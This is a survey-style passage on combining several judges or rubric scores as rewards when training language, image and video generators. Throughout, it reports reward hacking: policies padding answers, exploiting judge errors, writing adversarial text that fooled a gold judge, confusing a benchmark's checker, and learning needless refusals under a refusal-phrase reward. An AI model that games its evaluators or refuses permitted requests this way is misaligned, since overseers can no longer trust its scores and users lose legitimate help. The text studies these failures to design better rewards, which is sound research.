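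As the total rose, communication style stagnated. But the dimensions overlap, since a well-organized answer may score better on both style and reasoning, so a flat score can hide a loss. To remove the overlap, Xia and colleagues put the dimensions in a fixed order and calculated

$$u_p = \frac{v_p - \hat v_p}{\tau_p}$$

where $v_p$ is an answer's score on dimension *p*, $\hat v_p$ is the score that a linear regression predicts from the earlier dimensions, and $\tau_p$ is the typical size of the prediction error. What remains is the part of the score that the earlier dimensions don't explain. This remainder fell for both communication style and factual reliability.

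A falling remainder shows only that a dimension lagged behind the others, so it doesn't prove that answers became less factual. The evidence on conciseness is more direct. The researchers isolated the criteria that asked for it, which made up a third of the communication style weight, and found that scores on them fell steadily. The policy was listing irrelevant or redundant material, which satisfied more of the other criteria.

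Padding can raise an answer's total reward even when it lowers the conciseness score. Suppose a hypothetical reward gives content 90% of the weight and conciseness 10%. An answer that scores 0.7 on content and 0.8 on conciseness gets a total of 0.71. If padding raises the content score to 0.8 and lowers the conciseness score to 0.3, the total rises to 0.75.

The researchers' remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, normalizes each dimension's scores within the group and then averages them with equal weights, much as GDPO does with separate rewards. The table compares it with ordinary training and with rubric dropout, an alternative that randomly leaves out criteria. The trained models' scores are averaged over steps 400 to 600, when this kind of hacking usually appears.

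| Test | Before training | Ordinary rubric reward | Dropout (better of two settings) | Dimensions normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The total rubric score rose about as fast with normalization as without it, so the method didn't help merely by slowing training. Normalization beat dropout clearly in chat and science but barely in medicine, which fits the explanation, because the medical rubrics already spread their weight most evenly. The size of the gain on GPQA Diamond is uncertain, because the test has only 198 questions and the normalized policy's best checkpoint got about 12 more right than the policy did on average.

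Normalization reduced the padding but didn't stop it. At step 600, chat answers were 13% shorter than under the ordinary reward but had grown by 37% since step 400, about the same rate as before. Equal weights without normalization did worse than no remedy, scoring 64.8 on Arena-Hard. Xia and colleagues attribute this to dimensions with widely spread scores, which dominate a plain average.

The study used one judge for every criterion, so it tests splitting the dimensions but not using separate judges. Splitting them also gives some of the judge's mistakes more weight. If a rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria in three dimensions, and only one criterion concerns style, that criterion's weight rises from a twelfth to a third, so a wrong verdict on it matters four times as much.

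### Exploiting a judge's errors

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a policy's gains came from wrong verdicts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, three frontier models checked the same criteria. The researchers took the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three models rejected.

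With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These estimates are cautious because a criterion counted only if all three models rejected it, and they exclude any mistake that the three models share with the training judge.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a claim that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. Replacing the weak judge with a stronger one of the same type would therefore reduce the opportunities for hacking without much changing what kinds there are.

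Rubric dropout is meant to make such mistakes harder to exploit without improving the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the models' answers on separate benchmarks. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%.

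Their remedy drops a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, the same ones for every answer to a prompt. A template that satisfies only one criterion then gets no extra reward when that criterion is dropped, while a better answer still tends to score well on the rest. Dropping half the criteria raised the average late-training score that the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout, so the method limited the hacking but didn't prevent it.

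Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results at every model size by removing such criteria together. They also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. In medicine, it scored 27.0%, below ordinary training, possibly because answers differ most on the criteria the policy is starting to game.

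The judge's accuracy before training gives some warning of how badly a policy will fool it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on grade-school mathematics against judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang measured the depth of hacking as the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge would accept later:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

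Here FPR is the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers late in training, and FPR₀ is the same rate at the start. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, so *h* was 0.37. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge ended up accepting 99% of the same policy's wrong answers.

Over 12 pairings of judge and policy, the rank correlation between depth and the judge's initial accuracy was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). A judge's accuracy is the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The interval is too narrow because several pairings share a judge or a policy. Two judges with an accuracy of 0.84 ended at different depths, 0.67 and 0.82. The policy's average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 0.04 in any pairing, while using an answer key as the reward raised the larger policy's average accuracy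 by 0.054. Each run had a single judge, so the result doesn't show what happens when other judges contribute to the reward.

A judge's agreement with a stronger judge can be a poor guide to how well it works as a training reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason in writing with judges that give a score directly. A strong "gold" judge supplied the labels for training both kinds and evaluated the policies trained with them. On a fixed test, a large direct judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a small reasoning judge did, at 87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet every policy trained with a direct judge eventually began to score lower with the gold judge, while the scores of policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising.

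Those gains were not real improvements. One policy had learned to write adversarial text that deceived the gold judge too. That policy also scored near the top of a public creative-writing benchmark that used another model as judge. As with the hacks that survived ensembles, several models shared the weakness. A held-out judge could therefore have confirmed the false improvement, which the researchers discovered only by reading the outputs.

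Judges that make the same number of errors can do different amounts of damage in training. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two repairs that removed equally many errors from a checker led to policies up to 38 percentage points apart in true accuracy. Policies also find some errors more easily than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to study this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, reports that policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to exploit those less closely tied to the task.

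### Neglecting what no judge scores

Accurate verdicts can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this with the medical policy they had trained using the strong judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric.

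On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to checking whether claims were true or whether something unwanted was absent. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The omitted-attribute theorem predicts losses in qualities the rubrics don't score, but some of the losses were trade-offs between scored qualities, since a few criteria did penalize bad content. A loss of conciseness can be a trade-off on one prompt and neglect of an unscored quality on another, depending on whether the rubric mentions length.

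Adding a judge of the whole answer is one way to cover missing qualities. For chat, Xia and colleagues added a reward model for general preference. Much of its score repeats what the rubric already measures, so they applied the earlier formula with the preference score last. This keeps only the part of the preference score that the rubric dimensions can't predict, which they treat as one more dimension.

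| Reward | Average Arena-Hard score, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 67.4 |
| Preference model alone | 77.1 |
| Sum of the two | 78.1 |
| Rubric dimensions and preference, each normalized | 78.1 |
| The same, with the overlap removed | 79.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the preference model, which on its own beat the rubric by nearly 10 points. Arena-Hard, which also measures overall preference between answers, favors the preference model. Removing the preference score's overlap with the rubric added 1.5 points, but the remainder includes the preference model's own biases as well as qualities the rubric misses.

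The subtraction can also remove too much and rank a worse answer above a better one. Suppose a single rubric dimension has a correlation of 0.5 with preference. Two answers both score 1 on preference, but one scores 1 on the rubric and the other 0. Their remainders are 0.58 and 1.15, so their totals are 1.58 and 1.15, and the better answer ranks higher. If the correlation is 0.8, the totals become 1.33 and 1.67, and the worse answer ranks higher. This reversal happens whenever the correlation exceeds about 0.71, so developers who use the method should check how closely the judges' scores correlate.

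*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* tests separate judges more directly. The researchers trained the image generator Janus-Pro with rewards from a human-preference model, an object detector, a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, or the preference model and detector together. The preference model led to vivid, oversaturated pictures with more mistakes in their content. The object detector and the prompt-match model led to plain scenes centered on the requested objects, with less variety and lower aesthetic scores. Combining the preference model and detector gave more balanced results, but the colors were still too strong.

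All four rewards produced broken structures, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether existing judges could detect these faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had visible artifacts. Eight judges scored the clean image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward, the best of the eight at 68%, had ranked 81.8% of the artifact pairs in MJ-Bench correctly, so developers relying on that benchmark would have been too confident in its ability to detect these faults.

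The researchers then built an artifact judge by refining the instructions for a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with about 200 labeled images. It preferred the clean image 80% of the time. The table shows the effect of adding this judge to the reward for the larger version of Janus-Pro, as scored by GPT-4o, which was not part of the reward.

| Judges in the reward | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
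|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Preference | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Preference and artifacts | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Objects | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Objects and artifacts | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| Preference and objects | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| Preference, objects and artifacts | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on the preference judge alone made images prettier but less realistic than before training. Training on the preference and object judges together raised all three scores above their starting values, which is good evidence for combining complementary judges. Adding the artifact judge raised realism in every comparison. It lowered aesthetics when the reward included the preference judge, perhaps because much of the earlier aesthetic gain came from exaggerated color. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, realism rose under every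 reward, even without the artifact judge, and adding that judge raised it further.

A reward for safety can fail to measure usefulness in the same way. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. All their rewards for this task were fixed rules. The simplest checked for phrases such as "I cannot" and ignored the rest of the answer, apart from small adjustments for length and repetition. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5.

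Under these rewards, refusing earns more on average than answering whenever the chance that a question is risky exceeds one third, even though the numbers seem to favor the right behavior. In the basic training set, 36% of questions were risky, so a policy that ignored the image and always refused would earn 0.12 points on average, while one that always answered would lose 0.12. On ambiguous questions, which the researchers added in some runs, refusing earned 2 points and answering only 0.5.

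A much larger model then judged whether each response was reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic answer. The table shows the percentage of responses judged to be reward hacking for clearly harmless and clearly risky questions.

| What the reward measured | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or answer only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
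| Also word overlap with a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Also keywords for objects in the image | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Ambiguous questions raised the smallest model's hacking rate under the simplest reward to 48.1%. Larger models hacked less, but the simplest reward remained flawed. The evaluating model rated the largest policy's responses below those of its starting version 54.9% of the time under that reward, and 26.4% of the time when the reward also compared answers with a reference.

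Yao and colleagues also calculated the hacking rate among only the responses that earned more reward than the starting model's. In several runs, this rate was higher than the overall rate, which shows that the reward increases went disproportionately to bad responses. They interpret this as proof that training created new failures, but the starting model may have failed on some of the same questions. The comparison with its responses is therefore better evidence of harm.

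### Whether the weakest judge limits the reward

Suppose a reward averages three judges' scores, each from 0 to 1. If a trick raises one judge's score from 0.4 to 1.0, training will reinforce it as long as it lowers the other two scores by less than 0.6 in total. Halving that judge's weight reduces this limit to 0.3. A weak judge can therefore damage qualities that the other judges measure accurately, and giving it a lower weight limits the damage.

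If the trick doesn't lower scores on the other dimensions, the policy will tend to adopt it even when the weak judge's weight is small. Once every output in a group uses it, the judge gives them all about the same score and has little effect on GRPO's comparison. The dimension is then effectively unscored and the other judges work as before, unless normalizing each judge's scores separately magnifies the small differences that remain. Other judges, even accurate ones, protect the weak judge's dimension only where the qualities they score overlap with it.

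The last row of the refusal table comes closest to testing the effect of a weak judge. Yao and colleagues tried to check whether answers were based on the image by rewarding words from a list of objects in it and penalizing words found in neither that list nor the reference answer. A policy can earn this bonus by naming objects without using what the image shows. Hacking rose at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, compared with the reward that used only the reference answer. On the 320-question test set, 2.2 points is only seven responses, but a rise at every size is less likely to be chance. Hacking rates were still lower than under the simplest reward, by 13 to 15 points for the two smaller models but by only 1.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The weak judge therefore cancelled part of the benefit of the reference answer, and more than half of it for the 8-billion-parameter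 model.

A similar reward, with a vision-language model checking the evidence, reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5% on questions about charts. Yao and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability matters more than how much information it adds. That is plausible, but the two tests used different tasks, and the same large model was both the evidence judge and the final evaluator in the chart test. Some of the improvement may come from training the policy to produce answers that this model scores highly.

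Adding a simple second judge can also block an exploit that works on the first. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used its automatic checker as a reward and found that a policy had learned to confuse the language model inside the checker. Adding a general style check stopped the exploit. The style check only had to penalize the odd outputs that the exploit required, so it didn't need to recognize completed tasks better than the original checker did.

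When a composite reward uses a gate, one poor judge can limit the whole reward. A safety gate that wrongly passes an unsafe image lets the other judges reward its fidelity and beauty, and one that wrongly fails a safe image removes its reward on every dimension, however accurate the other judges are. Weighted sums limit the effect of one judge's errors better, but none of these experiments varied one judge's accuracy within a reward made of separate learned judges while keeping the rest fixed. Before adding a judge, developers can run a simpler test by training with and without it, then having people compare the outputs on every dimension, including those the new judge doesn't score.

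## Reports from teams that train image and design generators

Teams that build generators often publish results for the finished model and test only some parts of the reward. Their reports are still a good record of how developers divide the scoring in practice, which failures they run into, and what they add in response.

### Four judges for one image generator

*WeLM-Image* describes a generator that Tencent built for its messaging app WeChat. Each of its four vision-language judges works from different information.

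| Judge | What it sees | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt match | All the images for one prompt, with a list of criteria | A verdict and supporting evidence for each criterion and image |
| Aesthetics | One image at a time | A score learned from comparisons, with a separate check for deformed structures |
| Text rendering | The image, with a label for whether the prompt allows text | A penalty for wrong, malformed or unwanted text |
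| Naturalness | The image | A lower rating for plastic textures, repeated patterns and implausibly even lighting |

A separate program writes the prompt-match criteria before training, without seeing any image, so every attempt at a prompt is judged by the same criteria. The judge then examines all the attempts together. The team says this makes verdicts more consistent and small differences easier to see.

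The check for deformed structures addresses the weakness that the laboratory study of Janus-Pro found in existing judges. General vision-language models were poor at noticing malformed objects, but they explained a defect well once told its rough category. The team used those explanations to train a detector, which needed only a modest number of human labels.

The text judge treats text as optional for many prompts. For these prompts, garbled text lowers the reward, but correct, legible text does not. If a prompt does not allow for text, any visible text lowers the reward.

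Besides normalizing the judges' scores and weighting them by type of prompt, the team filters its training prompts by reward. Before training, it runs the generator several times on every prompt and keeps the prompts with a mid-range average reward and enough variation in reward between outputs. This removes many groups of outputs in which normalization would magnify trivial differences. Some remain because the total reward can vary a lot while one judge's scores hardly vary.

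For image editing, a single evaluator scores how well the result follows the instruction (*P*), how well it preserves everything else (*C*), and its visual quality (*Q*), each from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\text{edit}} = P\,(0.4 + 0.4C + 0.2Q)$$

A weighted sum would give an untouched copy of the original a good score for preserving everything, but this reward gives it zero because *P* is zero. A half-completed edit can still earn up to 0.5, which gives the policy more to learn from than a gate with a sharp threshold would.

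Every detail of the design is plausible, and the finished model is strong. The team tested which parts of the network to train, but reports no run with a judge removed or with one judge in place of four, so how much each judge contributed is unknown.

### Preference and rubrics: a case study

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, did test most of their additions one by one. They trained FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator with 32 billion parameters, on three rewards:

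- **Preference.** A reward model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from two unnamed models. The researchers repeated their main experiments with PickScore, the public preference model.
- **Faithfulness.** A Gemini model turned 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions about what the image should contain. A Qwen vision-language model answers them, and the score is the share of yes answers.
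- **Constraint.** Another 26,000 questions ask whether the image avoids what the user would not want. The same Qwen model answers these.

Two separate judges therefore score the three dimensions, which have equal weight after normalization. Ban and colleagues divide each score by its spread across the whole batch of 48 prompts rather than within each group, so a judge whose scores barely differ on one prompt has little influence there.

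The constraint is there because the faithfulness score only rewards things for being present. A policy can score well by adding objects that make the requested ones unmistakable. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After training on preference and faithfulness, the policy also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

Applying the constraint to every prompt removed unwanted decoration, but it also erased harmless background detail and in one case left a flat white field. Whether a detail is unwanted depends on what the user had in mind. A passer-by or some flowers may be fine when someone asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, but not when they specify a minimalist layout. The researchers therefore had a Gemini model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied the constraint only to strict ones. Two of the researchers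 labeled 400 prompts without seeing the model's labels, and their labels matched the model's on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time.

The table shows how often two evaluating models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, preferred the trained policy's images to the original model's, in percent.

| Reward | Arena votes: Gemini | Arena votes: GPT | PickScore: Gemini | PickScore: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
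| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Constraint added for every prompt | 60.5 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| Constraint added for strict prompts (Stage 1) | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Detectors for known exploits added (Stage 2) | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Stages 1 and 2 averaged (Stage 3) | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

With the faithfulness reward alone, the generator won only 36.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini, so combining the preference and faithfulness rewards worked much better than using either alone. This is some of the clearest evidence that complementary judges can improve a generator.

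The evidence for the constraint is less consistent. Compared with preference and faithfulness alone, the strict-only version trained with the Arena reward model gained 5.3 points when Gemini judged, but only 0.4 when GPT-5.4 did. With PickScore, it gained 0.4 points under Gemini and 7.4 under GPT-5.4. With a thousand test prompts, the margin of error is about three points either way, and each reward had only one training run. The evidence for limiting the constraint to strict prompts is stronger, since doing so raised all four win rates, though one rose by only half a point.

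### The audit and the veto

The researchers then examined 205 failures of the best Stage 1 policy and found two recurring exploits. The policy added unrequested garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style, in one case by naming the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow.

The Qwen model checks for garbled text and excessive realism. Garbled text is visible in a single image, but excessive realism is harder to judge in isolation, so the model compares the policy's image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, viewing the pair in both orders. Each check applies only where the behavior would be a fault, so a prompt that asks for a photograph doesn't trigger the realism check.

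A detected exploit cancels any positive preference score, and avoiding the exploit earns no reward. This veto worked much better than adding a reward for passing the checks. With the Arena reward model, Gemini's win rate was 63.5% with the veto and 52.6% with the added reward. With PickScore, the rates were 57.1% and 41.9%.

The veto lowers a flagged image's preference score only to the batch average, so the image can still outscore an unflagged one. Suppose an image that drifted towards realism has a normalized preference score of 1.2, which the veto cuts to zero. A proper cartoon that scores 0.5 would then lead on preference, but one that scores −0.3 would still trail, and only the other two rewards could reverse that order.

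Stage 2 did no better overall than Stage 1. Stage 1 lost clearly to the original model on 204 test prompts and Stage 2 on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Clean text accounted for 9% of Stage 2's wins, up from 3%. The checks apparently helped with one targeted fault while something else got worse. Averaging the two policies' trained weights kept some strengths of each and gave the best results in the table.

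Training a second generator, Ideogram 4, damaged its text rendering, so the researchers added a text-reading reward to every run. With Gemini as the judge, the model trained on only the preference and text-reading rewards won 26.6% of comparisons with the original model, while the model trained on the full Stage 1 reward won 55.3%. The researchers saw no clear exploits in the resulting images and added no veto, which suggests that developers have to repeat the audit for each generator instead of reusing a list of known faults.

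### Web pages scored in layers

Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward for web design and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with it. The model edits a page over up to 20 turns, reading a text description of the result as it goes. Its final reward is

$$R = G \cdot \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_k S_k - \text{penalties}\Bigr)$$

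*G* is 1 if the page passes every hard check and 0 otherwise. The checks test whether the page builds and displays, whether the model cheated, and whether a repair made anything else worse. The scores $S_k$ come from functional tests, measurements of the displayed page, written criteria, and comparisons with the seven other attempts at the same task. In one example they are 0.93, 0.89, 0.76 and 0.67. Weighting them by 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 and applying a small penalty gives a reward of 0.77.

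Each measurement is recorded with a way to exploit it and another measure that counters the exploit. For example, a policy could score well on consistent spacing by making every gap the same size, but this would lower its score for keeping related items close together. A measure can enter the reward only if it matches expert designers' judgments on at least 85% of pairs, responds to defects added on purpose, and gives stable results. It is also tested on pairs in which one page was built to exploit it and the other is one that experts like, and it can score the first page higher in at most 20% of these tests.

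Only seven of 16 measurements and six of ten rubric dimensions passed. The closeness measure was one that failed, so the reward never included the counterweight from the example. The spacing measure had passed its own test against gamed pages, which offers some protection. The expert panel labeled only 240 pairs, though Choubey and colleagues calculate that estimating agreement on one dimension to within five points takes about 385.

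Results from the two rubric judges modestly support matching judges to dimensions. One judge reads the code and measurements, and the other looks at screenshots. The screenshot judge's agreement with experts was 14 points higher on layout and 11 points higher on artistic direction. The code judge's agreement was 7 points higher on accessibility, much of which is invisible in a screenshot. On the other seven dimensions, the judges differed by five points or less.

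The expert panel decides which measures to admit, but its own scores never contribute to the reward. If the judges' scores on one type of task rise while those of the experts or a held-out judge stay flat, the system suspends that type of task until someone reviews it.

On kinds of task absent from training, experts preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's in 60.0% of 400 comparisons (95% interval 55.1% to 64.7%), exactly meeting the target the researchers had set in advance. The one target they missed was to keep pages for different briefs as distinct as before. Distinctiveness fell from 0.47 to 0.454. On tasks that asked for a particular artistic direction, judges supplied 80% of the reward, and the researchers think those judges favored a common taste. Without tools to inspect and revise its work, the trained model kept 35% of its gain and did no better than a model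 trained to write pages in one go.

The researchers didn't train a version without the gates, the written criteria or the comparisons. The policy improved under the layered reward, but a simpler reward might have worked as well.

### The case for one joint judge

The largest gap in the web-design reward was in composition, where only one of four measures passed the admission tests. This is consistent with the objection that some faults lie in how the parts of an output fit together.

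In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model generates video with sound, the clip can be perfectly synchronized but show the wrong event, or look beautiful but have sound with the wrong mood. They tested seven existing metrics for qualities such as video, audio and synchronization on 1,150 pairs of clips. Each metric alone matched people's preferences on 50.4% to 57.0% of the pairs. Averaging all seven on a common scale raised this to 58.7%. Their own judge, which evaluates the prompt, video and sound together, reached 68.4%.

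That ten-point lead may come from training rather than joint judgment. VA-Judger started as Qwen3-Omni, a general model that also processes the whole clip's video and audio. Given the same written criteria but no further training, Qwen3-Omni was right 57.8% of the time, slightly less often than the averaged metrics. The difference between the two models was VA-Judger's additional training, which included about 9,100 human-labeled comparisons. The existing metrics had no such training, and their average used equal weights. A fair test would train separate audio, video and synchronization judges on the same comparisons.

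The joint judge's advantage also shrank on clips from generators it had not seen in training, where it was right 63.4% of the time. One metric outside the group of seven, which measures how well the sound matches the prompt, scored 66.2% on those clips. It was close to chance on the other clips, so this is no reason to rely on it, but it does show that a narrow judge can sometimes do as well as a joint one.

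*WeLM-Image* provides some independent support for judging each example as a whole. When its developers filtered training data that combined several reference images, they tried cutoffs on separate scores for facial similarity, prompt match, text and aesthetics, but the cutoffs rejected many valid examples. A vision-language model that judged whether an example was usable caught nearly all the errors they had planted and rejected few good examples.

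Huang and colleagues split the reward when they train a generator. For each prompt, VA-Judger compares eight clips in pairs and scores them on five dimensions. The audio score trains the part of the generator that makes sound, and the video score trains the part that makes pictures. The average of the other three scores, for prompt match, audio-video consistency and overall coherence, trains both parts. VA-Judger produces all five scores in one response, so a halo effect could cause its judgment of one dimension to influence its scores on the others.

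Twenty people then chose the best of three clips for each of 200 prompts. They picked the generator trained with VA-Judger 62.3% of the time, one trained on separate metrics 27.6%, and the untrained generator 10.1%. This is strong evidence that VA-Judger is a better reward than that particular set of metrics.

Training with VA-Judger worsened one result, a measure of how far sound and picture are out of step, which rose from 0.430 to 0.592. Training on the separate metrics lowered it to 0.226. The researchers suspect that the lower figure reflects reward hacking, because that reward included the same measure, but this doesn't explain the increase with VA-Judger. The measure may be misleading, since it agrees with people's overall choices only 56% of the time, or VA-Judger may have given timing too little weight. Asking people specifically about synchronization would help to distinguish between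 these explanations.

### Safety and fairness in image training

Of the five systems, only Han and Lee's research prototype has a safety judge in its reward. Their controller receives a reward for the finished image and also, every few steps during generation, a reward for lowering the estimated risk.

The table shows results for three versions of Stable Diffusion, before and after adding the controller. The attacked prompts were rewritten to evade safety measures. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better. For prompt match, higher is better.

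| Version | Unsafe, original prompts (%) | Unsafe, attacked prompts (%) | FID | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41 → 21 | 49 → 17 | 14.43 → 15.76 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| 2.0 | 42 → 19 | 47 → 20 | 14.12 → 16.54 | 0.34 → 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 44 → 23 | 52 → 19 | 13.97 → 16.31 | 0.32 → 0.30 |

The controller cut the share of unsafe images by roughly half or more in every case except version 3.0's original prompts, where the reduction was slightly smaller. FID, where lower is better, rose by 9% to 17%. It would have risen more without the judges of quality. When the researchers removed the whole reward for the finished image on version 1.5, FID rose to 18.43, so that part of the reward had prevented about two thirds of the increase. Prompt match also fell further, to 0.27, but that is weaker evidence because the reward and the test used the same kind of score.

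Safety changed little in that comparison. The unsafe share was 22% without the final reward and 19% with it, while in the main results it was 21% for the complete system. Han and Lee also checked their results with Q16, a safety classifier not used in training, and reported a statistically significant improvement over the strongest rival method.

No team reports using a fairness judge in any of the five systems. The fairness rewards described earlier, including Pinterest's, come from research experiments. The training method could accommodate such a judge, since Ban and colleagues already generate 24 images per prompt, enough to measure the balance of a set. Developers would still have to choose a target and decide which prompts it applies to, much as they had to decide when the constraint should apply.

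### What builders' reports can and cannot show

Human comparisons are the most convincing evidence in these reports. On Arena's public leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 points to 1,190 after Stage 1 and 1,202 after Stage 3. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The Stage 3 policy's win rate was close to that with automated judges, at 66% with Gemini and 57% with GPT-5.4. But the last 12 points are within the leaderboard's margin of error, and nobody tested Stage 2 there. The human votes therefore support the reward as a whole but provide little evidence about the veto.

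Gemini's higher figure may partly reflect its role in the project. Gemini models wrote the rubric questions and labeled the users' intent. Gemini 3.5 Flash then rewrote the test prompts, chose the best of five checkpoints from each run, and scored the result on the same prompts. Selecting and scoring checkpoints on the same prompts inflates the win rate even if the judge is fair. Arena's votes also trained the preference model, so the leaderboard measures whether the policy's outputs appeal to the kind of people whose choices shaped its reward. Appealing to those people is a sensible goal for a product, but an independent panel would provide a broader test.

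Benchmarks can have similar ties. Among open models, *WeLM-Image* ranks first on two tests of single-image editing, one built by its own team and the other by a group that includes several of its contributors. It ranks second and third on the other two tests. Its team's benchmark also resembles the training reward, since both use prewritten checklists and a vision-language judge to assess the edit, what it preserved and its visual quality. The model does well on all four tests, and the differences at the top are small, but the two outside tests are a safer guide to how it compares with other models.

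Ban and colleagues trained versions with a faithfulness reward alone, a preference reward alone, and both together, so they can say that adding faithfulness to preference helped. But none of the five teams trained the same generator both with separate judges and with a single judge that had learned from the same labels. Their reports can therefore show that rewards with several dimensions work in practice, but not that each dimension needs its own model.
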